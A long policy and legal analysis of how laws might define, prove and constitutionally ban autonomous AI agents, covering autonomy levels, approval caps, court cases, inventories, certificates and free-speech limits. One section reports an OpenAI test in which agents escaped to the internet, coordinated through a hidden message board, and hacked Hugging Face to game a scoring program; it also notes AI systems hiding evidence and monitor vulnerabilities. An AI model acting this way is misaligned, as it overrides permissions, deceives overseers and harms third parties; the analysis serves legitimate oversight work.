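Some definitions would cover no product now on sale. None of the products in the table is known to meet ControlAI's test of power over the state, or the second American test, the ability to disempower or destroy humanity. This is not a flaw in a law aimed at future systems, but such a law would not restrict a current agent with access to a bank card.

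A ban modelled on China's definition of unacceptable weapons, which covers only machines that nobody can stop, would also cover almost no current agents. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They singled out four that run autonomously and have no documented stop option, but the companies that make these agents could comply by adding a stop button.

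The cap would mostly restrict particular settings. For instance, it would leave Dots on sale but could block a feature OpenAI is planning. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, reports that users currently review the items and the total, choose a card and approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects to let them later approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time.

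The cap doesn't specify whether such advance permission counts as approval. The statute could count it if the user sets a maximum amount and an expiry date, such as $100 a week on groceries until the end of the month.

The statute must also require approval by a *person*, as Meta's agent Muse shows. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), a separate program called Sentinel allows each of Muse's actions, blocks it or sends it to the user. If the law required only "approval", Sentinel could give it thousands of times a day. Sentinel is a useful safeguard because it may well stop some actions that a careless user would accept, but its approval isn't human control.

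### One product, several levels

Claude Code appears twice in the last column of the table because its users can turn approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions.

On the Feng scale, requiring approval for each action keeps the agent at level 4 or below, and automatic approval moves it towards level 5. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. If a programmer turns on automatic approval but watches the screen and steps in to redirect the work, the session's settings fit level 5, but the programmer is behaving more like a level 2 collaborator.

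Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code's turns last, counting a turn from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February.

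A law prohibiting unattended runs of more than 45 minutes would have covered only about one turn in a thousand in January. But if long turns were spread evenly, a programmer who made 100 requests a day would have broken it about every ten days. Anthropic found in a later study that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so many of them would have been at risk, and the limit could have affected most of the heaviest customers.

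The lengthening was smooth across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work. An evaluation before release could not have predicted how much autonomy customers would later allow. Anthropic's data support its description of autonomy as "not a fixed property of a model or system".

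Anthropic advises governments not to require approval of every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Among its staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but the Cigna doctors' hurried approvals are independent evidence for the same view.

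Anthropic's figures from other companies' agents are less certain, because it had Claude classify the data. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, though Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. The share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, so people may be least involved where mistakes are hardest to spot. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

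ChatGPT spans an even wider range of levels than Claude Code. Staufer and colleagues put ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research", which searches many sources to write a report, anywhere from level 3 to level 5. If the cap on unapproved actions counted searches, deep research could exceed it while writing a harmless report. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, ChatGPT can also perform tasks on a schedule or when something happens, such as an email arriving. The user decides what it can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval.

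A ban therefore has to specify whether it applies to a product, a setting or an individual use. If it covers any product that can run at level 5, ChatGPT is illegal even for someone who only asks it for recipes. If it covers settings, OpenAI has to remove some of them. If it covers uses, the offender may be a subscriber who didn't know the line existed.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and chose 30 agents that were publicly available by the end of 2025. Each had to handle general tasks, make at least three tool calls by itself and be able to change things on a computer. Business workflow agents were the largest group.

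| Type | Number | Typical autonomy on the Feng scale |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3 |
| Browser and device agents | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Levels 1 to 2 while a company sets them up, often 3 to 5 afterwards |

A ban that started at level 5 would cover Comet on some jobs, as well as agents that companies build with HubSpot Breeze. Breeze agents require approval by default but can run without it when a change in the data triggers them. The ban would miss ChatGPT Agent, which is at levels 2 to 4. This would be an odd result, because ChatGPT Agent can act on websites all over the internet, while Breeze agents mainly work on a company's own customer records.

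Nearly all 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A capability-based ban that covered those three families would remove almost the whole market, including business software whose makers never trained a model. Because the agents share so few model families, regulators could learn a good deal by testing a few models. They would still have to test the agents separately, since tools, memory and approval settings affect what an agent does.

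The developers have published little that would help. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries, and no internal safety results for 25 of the agents. They relied on public documents and did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive corrections. The autonomy levels they assigned therefore depend partly on how companies describe their own products, as Tesla's did.

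### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet's high level of autonomy did not decide the leading American case about it. The result depended on whose computer had contacted Amazon.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant's traffic. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted an injunction barring the assistant from Amazon's site. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* recounts.

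The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. When a Comet user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user, with the assistant's help, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminals.

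The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws on the evidence so far, and it returned the case to the district court. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", it wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Amazon can still restrict its customers' use of agents through its terms of service, and the court did not rule out other claims against Perplexity. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact a website directly.

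That last possibility matters for Dots and Muse. Both work on cloud computers that their makers provide, so a request to a shop may come from the company's machine instead of the customer's. That could leave Meta more exposed under the hacking laws than Perplexity, even though Muse asks before it buys and Comet doesn't. Steele reports that Amazon moved to block Muse almost immediately. A developer that wanted Perplexity's protection could send its agent's traffic through the customer's browser without making the agent any less autonomous.

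The reasoning would also complicate a ban on agents. Suppose a statute punished "whoever takes more than 20 consecutive actions without approval". If the agent is a tool and its user is the one acting, the shopper has committed the offence and the developer may not have. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the case alongside McCarthy, observes that a provider could become the legal actor by doing enough to help its users, but nobody knows how much is enough. A statute that gave the developer its own duty, such as building the cap into the product, would avoid the question of who acted.

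### Agents that were never for sale

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of an OpenAI test, not a product. The company was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market by late August, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's account gives the following sequence.

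| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the system and clears the message board without recognising its importance |
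| 8 July | Agents create a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

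That is an average of about 25 actions for each attacking agent, not far above the cap of 20. The group averaged about 163 actions an hour and would have used up a shared allowance of 20 in seven or eight minutes. But to apply a shared cap, somebody would first have had to recognise that the agents were a group, and OpenAI had given them separate tasks and had not enabled communication between them.

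Their assigned tasks would not have looked suspicious under an architecture-based definition either. Each agent had a bounded job, which was to solve one exercise and stop. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had obtained by cheating. Press reports commonly described the attack as a search for the answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding each other. According to OpenAI, its own version of the program did not check how an agent had found an answer, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores.

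A law limited to systems that a company sells or makes available would not cover any of this activity by the research model. The AI Kill Switch Act has roughly that limit, and Staufer and colleagues' index also excludes internal systems. The Sanders–Casar bill would cover development, but only of systems that meet its definition of superintelligence.

Inspectors who test only finished products may also get too favorable an impression of how models behave inside a laboratory. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran in ChatGPT's normal scaffold with its usual instructions.

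A legislature could close the gap by prohibiting anyone from running certain agents, whether or not they sell them. Developers would reasonably ask for an exemption for safety tests, since nobody can learn how well a model hacks without letting it try. An exemption for any test in an isolated environment would be too broad, because OpenAI had tested this environment and believed it was isolated. The legislature could also require live monitoring of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had such monitors but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

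## Proving that a system is on the wrong side of the line

OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, even though it owned the computers, the models and the logs. An outside enforcer has much less access to evidence about a suspected agent, because most of it belongs to the people under investigation. Each kind of evidence is also more useful for some definitions of a prohibited agent than for others.

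### Who holds the evidence

Suppose a law caps agents at 20 consecutive actions without approval, and an inspector suspects the café owner of breaking it. Her bank's records show 26 payments to different shops in four minutes, starting at 3 a.m. Nobody types that fast, so software almost certainly made the payments. But the records don't show whether she approved the whole batch before going to bed. Her scaffold's log might show whether she did, if she kept one and hasn't edited it.

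| Evidence | Usual holder | What it proves best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and settings | Operator, or the developer of a commercial product | Architecture, and whether approvals were off | An operator can change a setting before the inspector arrives |
| Training records | Model maker | Architecture, including rewards and computation | They don't cover a scaffold that somebody adds later |
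| Test results | Maker, evaluator or regulator | Capability | A failed test is weak evidence that an ability is absent |
| Action logs | Operator, sometimes the host | Conduct | The holder can edit them or leave things out |
| Payment and network records | Banks, shops, internet companies | Conduct outside the system | They rarely show who approved an action |
| Staff testimony | Employees | Purpose and knowledge | Staff may misjudge what a system can do |

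A violation is easier to prove under a conduct-based definition, because banks and shops keep their own records and have no reason to protect the café owner. Under an architecture-based definition, the best evidence may be training records that only the model's maker has.

Logs become more useful if they are tamper-evident. In a common design, each entry carries a short code called a hash, which the software calculates from the entry and the hash before it:

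*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ).

If the café owner deletes the fourteenth payment, every later hash stops matching. She could recalculate them all, so the law would also have to require her software to send the latest hash to an outsider, perhaps once an hour. Even then, the log only shows that nobody changed the recorded entries. If an agent pays through a channel the logger doesn't monitor, the payment isn't recorded. On 6 October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat the tools that record it as security-critical infrastructure.

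Evidence can also disappear when a company replaces a model. According to Congressman Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve forensic records, including a model's weights and its telemetry (automatically recorded data on how the system ran). With the weights and the original scaffold, an inspector could rerun a suspicious job. Models don't always make the same choices, so a single rerun may go differently, but 50 runs would show how often the agent skips an approval.

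Employees are the best witnesses to purpose. An engineer can testify that her manager wanted the step counter reset at 19, which a prosecutor could not learn from the logs. Employees are less reliable on what a system can do. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey on the use of models provided little evidence about overall risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A prosecutor should therefore ask employees what they did and what they were told, and get evidence of the system's abilities elsewhere.

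### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Some of this evidence would exist before any investigation if organisations had to record which agents they run. In June 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed an amendment centred on inventories of agents, verifiable identities and tamper-evident logs. On 9 September he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on the same subject.

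The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, to write standards for controlling agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a release from the congressman's office, lists what they would help organisations to do:

- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on their systems
- verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word
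- watch agents in real time for data theft, hijacking by hidden instructions, and behaviour outside their approved limits
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time

NIST would have a year after enactment to finish the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

All of this would be voluntary for most organisations, such as a private hospital with no federal contract, but not for federal agencies and their contractors. Gottheimer's office says the bill would require both to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Axios says only that it would push contractors bidding for new work to meet the standards.

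Gottheimer has described the bill as putting "a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). That greatly overstates what the bill does, because an official can refuse a driver's licence, and the bill gives no official that power over private agents. It is closer to advice on how to keep a good list of one's agents.

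The release doesn't define "AI agent", so it doesn't show whether Gottheimer changed his definition after June. IANS describes agents as software that can perform tasks, make decisions and interact with computer systems "with limited human involvement". The script that reorders flour might count as an agent under that wording. This is fine for an inventory, because the bakery would only have to add the script to a list. A criminal ban with the same wording would outlaw the script, so Congress should not reuse an inventory's definition for a prohibition merely because it is already law.

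The inventories could still help to prove a breach. Suppose a company's records show that its purchasing assistant may spend up to $100 without approval, and its log shows an unapproved payment of $900. A prosecutor can prove both the limit and the breach from the company's own records, with little need for an expert witness. Unfortunately, the organisations that volunteer to keep such records are probably the least likely to run a prohibited agent.

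### Certificates and identifiers

Feng and colleagues propose an "autonomy certificate", issued before an agent is deployed. It would set the maximum level of autonomy at which the agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment.

To get a certificate, a developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument, with evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The outside body could be a government agency, a non-profit such as METR or a company. It would test the agent privately, then either issue the certificate or ask the developer to revise the agent or the argument. The certificate would be kept with the agent's technical data, where other developers and agents could read it.

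A tester who starts from scratch adds human help one level at a time and needs five rounds to confirm a level 1 agent. To reduce the number of rounds, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down from there.

Any change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, although renewal would be faster for minor changes. This is sensible for a product with a fixed set of tools, but a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and the user chooses which ones. A certifier couldn't test every combination, so it would have to certify the agent with the most dangerous set of tools the agent allows, and with approvals off if users can switch them off. Many popular products would then get a level 5 certificate, even if most people use them cautiously.

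A legislature would also need to change Feng and colleagues' definition of a "user", which is whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI". Under that definition, an agent could hold a level 2 certificate because it works in close collaboration with another agent, with no person involved. The definition makes sense for engineers who combine agents from different companies, but it would defeat the purpose of a statute on human control.

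An agent identifier is a simpler tool, a label sent with an agent's requests that names the agent's developer or operator. The issuer signs the label with a secret key to make it hard to forge, and a shop's website checks the signature with a matching public key. Infoblox, a company that supports Gottheimer's bill, wants agent discovery to build on the domain name system, which already connects web addresses to the computers behind them.

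An identifier shows who is responsible for an agent, but not how autonomous the agent is. The café owner's assistant would carry the same identifier whether she approved every payment or none. Identifiers are useful as evidence mainly because they connect records. An investigator who finds the same identifier in the logs of a bank, a wholesaler and a courier can reconstruct a job that none of the three saw in full.

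Neither device helps much against people who never register. Feng and colleagues assume a developer who wants a certificate, but the operator of a prohibited agent would not apply for one. An unlabelled agent can also control an ordinary browser and look like its user. Operators have little incentive to cooperate. Perplexity, for example, declined to add a label that would have let Amazon block its assistant.

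Registration works better when it brings a benefit, such as the access to large platforms that Senator Warner's bill offers registered providers. Banks and cloud companies could likewise refuse unlabelled agents. But they would then have to tell unlabelled agents from people, and the obvious way is to make people prove they are human before they pay for anything, which would be a heavy burden on everyone who has never used an agent.

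### Deciding the doubtful cases

Even with good records, some products will remain hard to classify. In a hypothetical review of 1,000 products, 50 are prohibited agents. The evidence shows that 700 products are lawful and 20 are prohibited. The other 280 are unclear. Unknown to regulators, 250 of these are lawful and 30 are prohibited.

If developers have to prove that their products are lawful, all 280 stay off the market, including 250 that are lawful. If the government has to prove that a product is prohibited, all 280 stay on sale, including 30 prohibited agents. Putting the burden on developers does less harm overall only if missing one agent is more than about eight times (250/30) as harmful as banning one lawful product. That is surely true of an agent that might copy itself and escape, but not of one that might overspend on groceries.

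Better evidence reduces errors under either rule. If compulsory logs resolved half of the unclear cases in each group, there would be 125 wrongful bans under one rule and 15 missed agents under the other.

Legislatures have several ways to shift or soften the burden.

| Method | Wrongful bans | Missed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Many, and lawful products wait too | Few among applicants, but it misses anyone who never applies |
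| Presumption of a breach | Few if the triggering fact is rare among lawful products | Those whose operators avoid the trigger |
| Safe harbour | Almost none among products that meet its conditions | Dangerous agents that also meet them |
| Advisory ruling | Few among developers who ask | Any agent that a mistaken ruling clears |
| Power to update the definition | Products that were lawful when people bought them | Agents released before the update |

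Licensing puts the whole burden on the developer, and it takes time. If each of the 1,000 products needed a two-week evaluation, which is about what METR takes for one model, 40 teams would need a year to evaluate them all. The law would also have to define which products need a licence, which would raise the same arguments about autonomy at a different threshold. A mistake would do less harm, though, because a developer who applied unnecessarily would lose some weeks instead of facing prison.

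A presumption is a narrower tool, and its effect depends on what triggers it. ControlAI's draft presumes a substantial risk whenever work materially improves a dangerous skill, which ordinary progress will often do. Missing evidence would be a better trigger, because honest developers could avoid it by keeping their records. If a company had to keep logs and deleted them, a court could presume that the logs recorded more than 20 unapproved actions, and the company could try to prove otherwise.

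A safe harbour guarantees that a product is lawful if it meets listed conditions. A statute might protect any assistant that spends no more than $100 a week, requires a person to approve each new seller and stops when the job ends. Most small developers would probably build to those conditions without hiring a lawyer, but a determined evader could also study them for gaps. An agent that spends nothing could qualify while it ruins someone's reputation by email, so the harbour should protect only the activities that its conditions address.

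Advisory rulings suit unusual products. A developer describes a design, and the agency replies whether the law covers it. The danger is that the agency later reverses itself, as the ATF did on bump stocks after owners had relied on its repeated assurances. A ruling on an agent should therefore protect people who relied on it, with the protection lasting for a stated period, and should lapse if the developer changes the product or described it falsely.

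Finally, the legislature can let a regulator change the definition, for instance by raising the cap from 20 actions to 40 or adding a newly discovered way of resetting it. AI changes too quickly for a definition that only Congress can amend. But the statute has to grant this power explicitly. The ATF lost the bump-stock case because the Court rejected its claim that the 1934 text already covered bump stocks. Developers also need notice of changes. A regulator that can loosen a ban may come under pressure from the companies it regulates.

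### What a foreign inspector could verify

A treaty makes proof harder, because the party that holds the evidence may be a government that wants to cheat. A foreign inspector could visit a data centre, count its chips and measure its electricity use, but finding a prohibited agent there would be harder. The scaffold might be 100 lines of code, which staff could delete before the visit and restore afterwards. The host country could supply logs from a harmless system, and it would have legitimate reasons to refuse access to its military networks or its companies' training records.

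Chips are a better object for inspection because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies, so countries can track them from the factory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, relies on this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its draft agreement, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill begins. Countries would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

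The two numbers fit together. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would need

10²⁴ / (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or two years, to reach the training limit. A small hidden cluster is therefore not much of a threat to the agreement, at least until better methods reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs. MIRI's draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. That part is much more difficult to check, since a researcher can have an idea anywhere.

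None of this separates services from agents. A monitored data centre can run translators or autonomous purchasing agents on the same chips, and they look much the same from outside. MIRI accepts this limitation because it wants to stop the development of more capable models while people keep using existing ones. Governments that wanted a treaty banning agents themselves would have to trust each other's police or rely on spies and informants. A more realistic treaty might limit computation internationally and leave each country to regulate agents at home.

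### Evaluators inside the companies

Domestic inspectors could see much more than foreign ones if companies gave them access, as a few evaluators already have. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information on how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

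On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees got company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

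On 5 November, METR published its findings on whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its team worked for 11 weeks between August and October, and much of that work came before the new arrangement. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training computation, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

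METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models, as Lorica notes. If a statute prohibited AI research that doubles a company's rate of progress, METR could not have proved a breach beyond reasonable doubt, even though it had better evidence than most prosecutors could expect to have.

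METR had a similar difficulty with Anthropic's safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In a separate review on 20 October of the risk that models pursue aims of their own, it was not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk.

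The public can check even less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. This is reasonable for a voluntary review, but in court the defendant would have to see the evidence, and the judge might have to close the courtroom to hear it.

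*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued a month before the announcement that METR could not do the job because it was too small and too close to the company. It quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. The criticism of METR's independence now seems somewhat overstated, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. The point about authority is correct, because METR depends on the company's invitation, whereas a bank examiner has a legal right to stay in the building. A legislature that wanted evaluators to help enforce a ban would have to give them a right of access that the company can't withdraw and a duty to report breaches.

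Inspectors would also have to examine the systems that produce the evidence. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. On 22 October, METR reported that they had found new vulnerabilities. An inspector who trusted that system's records without testing it might clear an agent that had learned to evade monitoring.

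## Free-speech limits on banning agent software

In the United States, a ban on agents would face two main constitutional challenges. The First Amendment limits laws that restrict speech, and courts have often treated computer code as speech. Separately, a criminal law is void if it is too vague to tell people what it forbids. If either challenge succeeds, the prosecution will fail even if the prosecutor can prove every fact.

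### Four things a ban could target

In a case like the café owner's, a ban could apply to the programmer who published the 100-line loop, a company that published the model's weights, the café owner who ran the agent, or a business that sells access to a finished agent. Free-speech law treats these people differently, mainly because they differ greatly in how much they communicate to others.

| Target | Who receives it | Free-speech claim |
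|---|---|---|
| Publishing source code | Programmers, who can read it | Strong |
| Publishing model weights | Researchers, who study parts of them, and anyone who wants to run the model | Disputed |
| Running an agent | A computer, and the shops and people the agent deals with | Weak, unless the agent publishes its owner's messages |
| Selling access to an agent | Customers, who read what it writes and rely on what it does | Weak for its actions, stronger for its text |

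Source code is program text that programmers can read. Other software translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The leading cases began when people tried to publish source code, object code or both.

### Bernstein, Junger and Corley

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, partly to protest American export rules. The rules restricted encryption but not hash functions, a common mathematical tool, and Snuffle showed how easily a programmer could turn a hash function into an encryption program. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told Bernstein he needed a licence to publish it online. He sued in 1995.

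In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) wrote for a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. She held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so export rules that required a licence before publication were a prior restraint on speech. Courts allow such a restraint only with strict safeguards, which normally include a short, fixed time limit and prompt review by a judge. The export rules lacked both. They let officials refuse a licence on vague national security grounds and set no deadline once officials referred an application to the president. Fletcher expressed no view on object code.

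Her famous opinion has no binding force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 to rehear the case. The government then loosened the rules. Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the case went back to the trial court, where Bernstein lost in 2003 because he no longer had standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said he would need a licence to export the same code electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court then considers what the code can do when deciding whether the government may restrict it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules,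 which had changed in the meantime, were lawful. The ruling that source code is protected still binds federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, went against the publisher. Eric Corley ran a hacker magazine whose website posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that bans trafficking in such tools. The Second Circuit (2001) agreed that both source code and object code can be speech, but it upheld an order barring Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. That decision remains binding in New York.

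### Separating expression from function

The court in *Corley* rejected a comparison between code and recipes because a cook must read a recipe and decide to follow it, whereas a program can act as soon as somebody clicks a mouse. Code therefore has a functional part as well as an expressive one, and a law may target the functional part. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan engraved on it. The government can ban the key because it opens locks, even though the ban also removes the slogan from circulation.

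The court also distinguished code by its audience. A programmer communicating with another programmer is speaking, but commands to a computer are never protected speech. Messages to a program's user may or may not be protected. In an earlier case, the sellers of a trading program called Recurrence told customers to obey its signals to buy and sell currency futures "with no second-guessing". The Second Circuit ruled in 2000 that the government could require the sellers to register as trading advisers, because customers were meant to follow the program mechanically. The signals might have been speech to a customer who treated them as advice to consider.

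This reasoning applies well to agents. An agent that buys groceries without asking leaves its owner even less room for judgment than Recurrence did, whereas a chatbot that recommends a recipe leaves the user free to decide whether to follow it.

If a law does burden speech, a court works through roughly these steps.

1. It asks whether the law is justified without reference to the content of the speech. If the law targets a message, the court applies strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive this. If the law targets something else, such as a program's function, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, which consists of the remaining steps.
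2. The government must have a substantial interest. It has to show that the harm is real and that the law will reduce it "in a direct and material way".
3. That interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression.
4. The law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, although it need not be the gentlest law possible.

The ban on DeCSS survived First Amendment review. It applied to the program because the program unlocked DVDs, regardless of what a reader might learn from the code. Protecting copyrighted films was a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. Corley argued that the government could instead punish people who copied films. The court answered that a single posting could make the program instantly available to anyone, and that Corley had suggested no milder restriction that would prevent this.

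Later Supreme Court decisions have made a ban harder to defend in some ways and easier in others. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law that singles out a topic on its face gets strict scrutiny even if the motive was innocent, so a ban on "instructions for building agents" would probably fail. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which struck down buffer zones around abortion clinics, the Court required the government to show that measures less harmful to speech would not work. But in *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the justices upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market, and they gave considerable weight to Congress's predictions about what China might do with users' data. That deference would help to defend a ban on agents, because much of the feared harm has not happened yet.

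### Gun-printing files in New Jersey

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol without a serial number. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts how the company kept fighting after it settled an earlier dispute. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, and the company sued.

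On 12 February 2026, Judge Krause, writing for a unanimous Third Circuit panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that it does not cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. *Junger* had compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read either. Krause replied that writing a score cannot by itself make anything happen. She also borrowed law professor Orin Kerr's comparison to robbing a bank, which isn't protected speech even though it may be the best way to teach bank robbery.

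Under her test, anyone claiming protection must show that the code is expressive. A court looks at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it communicates. The company had listed its file types and called the files "an important expression" of technical and political ideas, without explaining what any of them conveyed or how people used them. It had declined the trial court's offer to let it add such facts. It therefore lost without any court deciding whether a gun-printing file is speech.

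Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection by confirming that code can be speech, but that the result will depend on how expressive judges find the code. In its *Petition and Appendix* (2026), Defense Distributed asks the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness. The Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) docket shows that New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, then filed a response on 25 November at the Court's request. The petition was still pending in early December.

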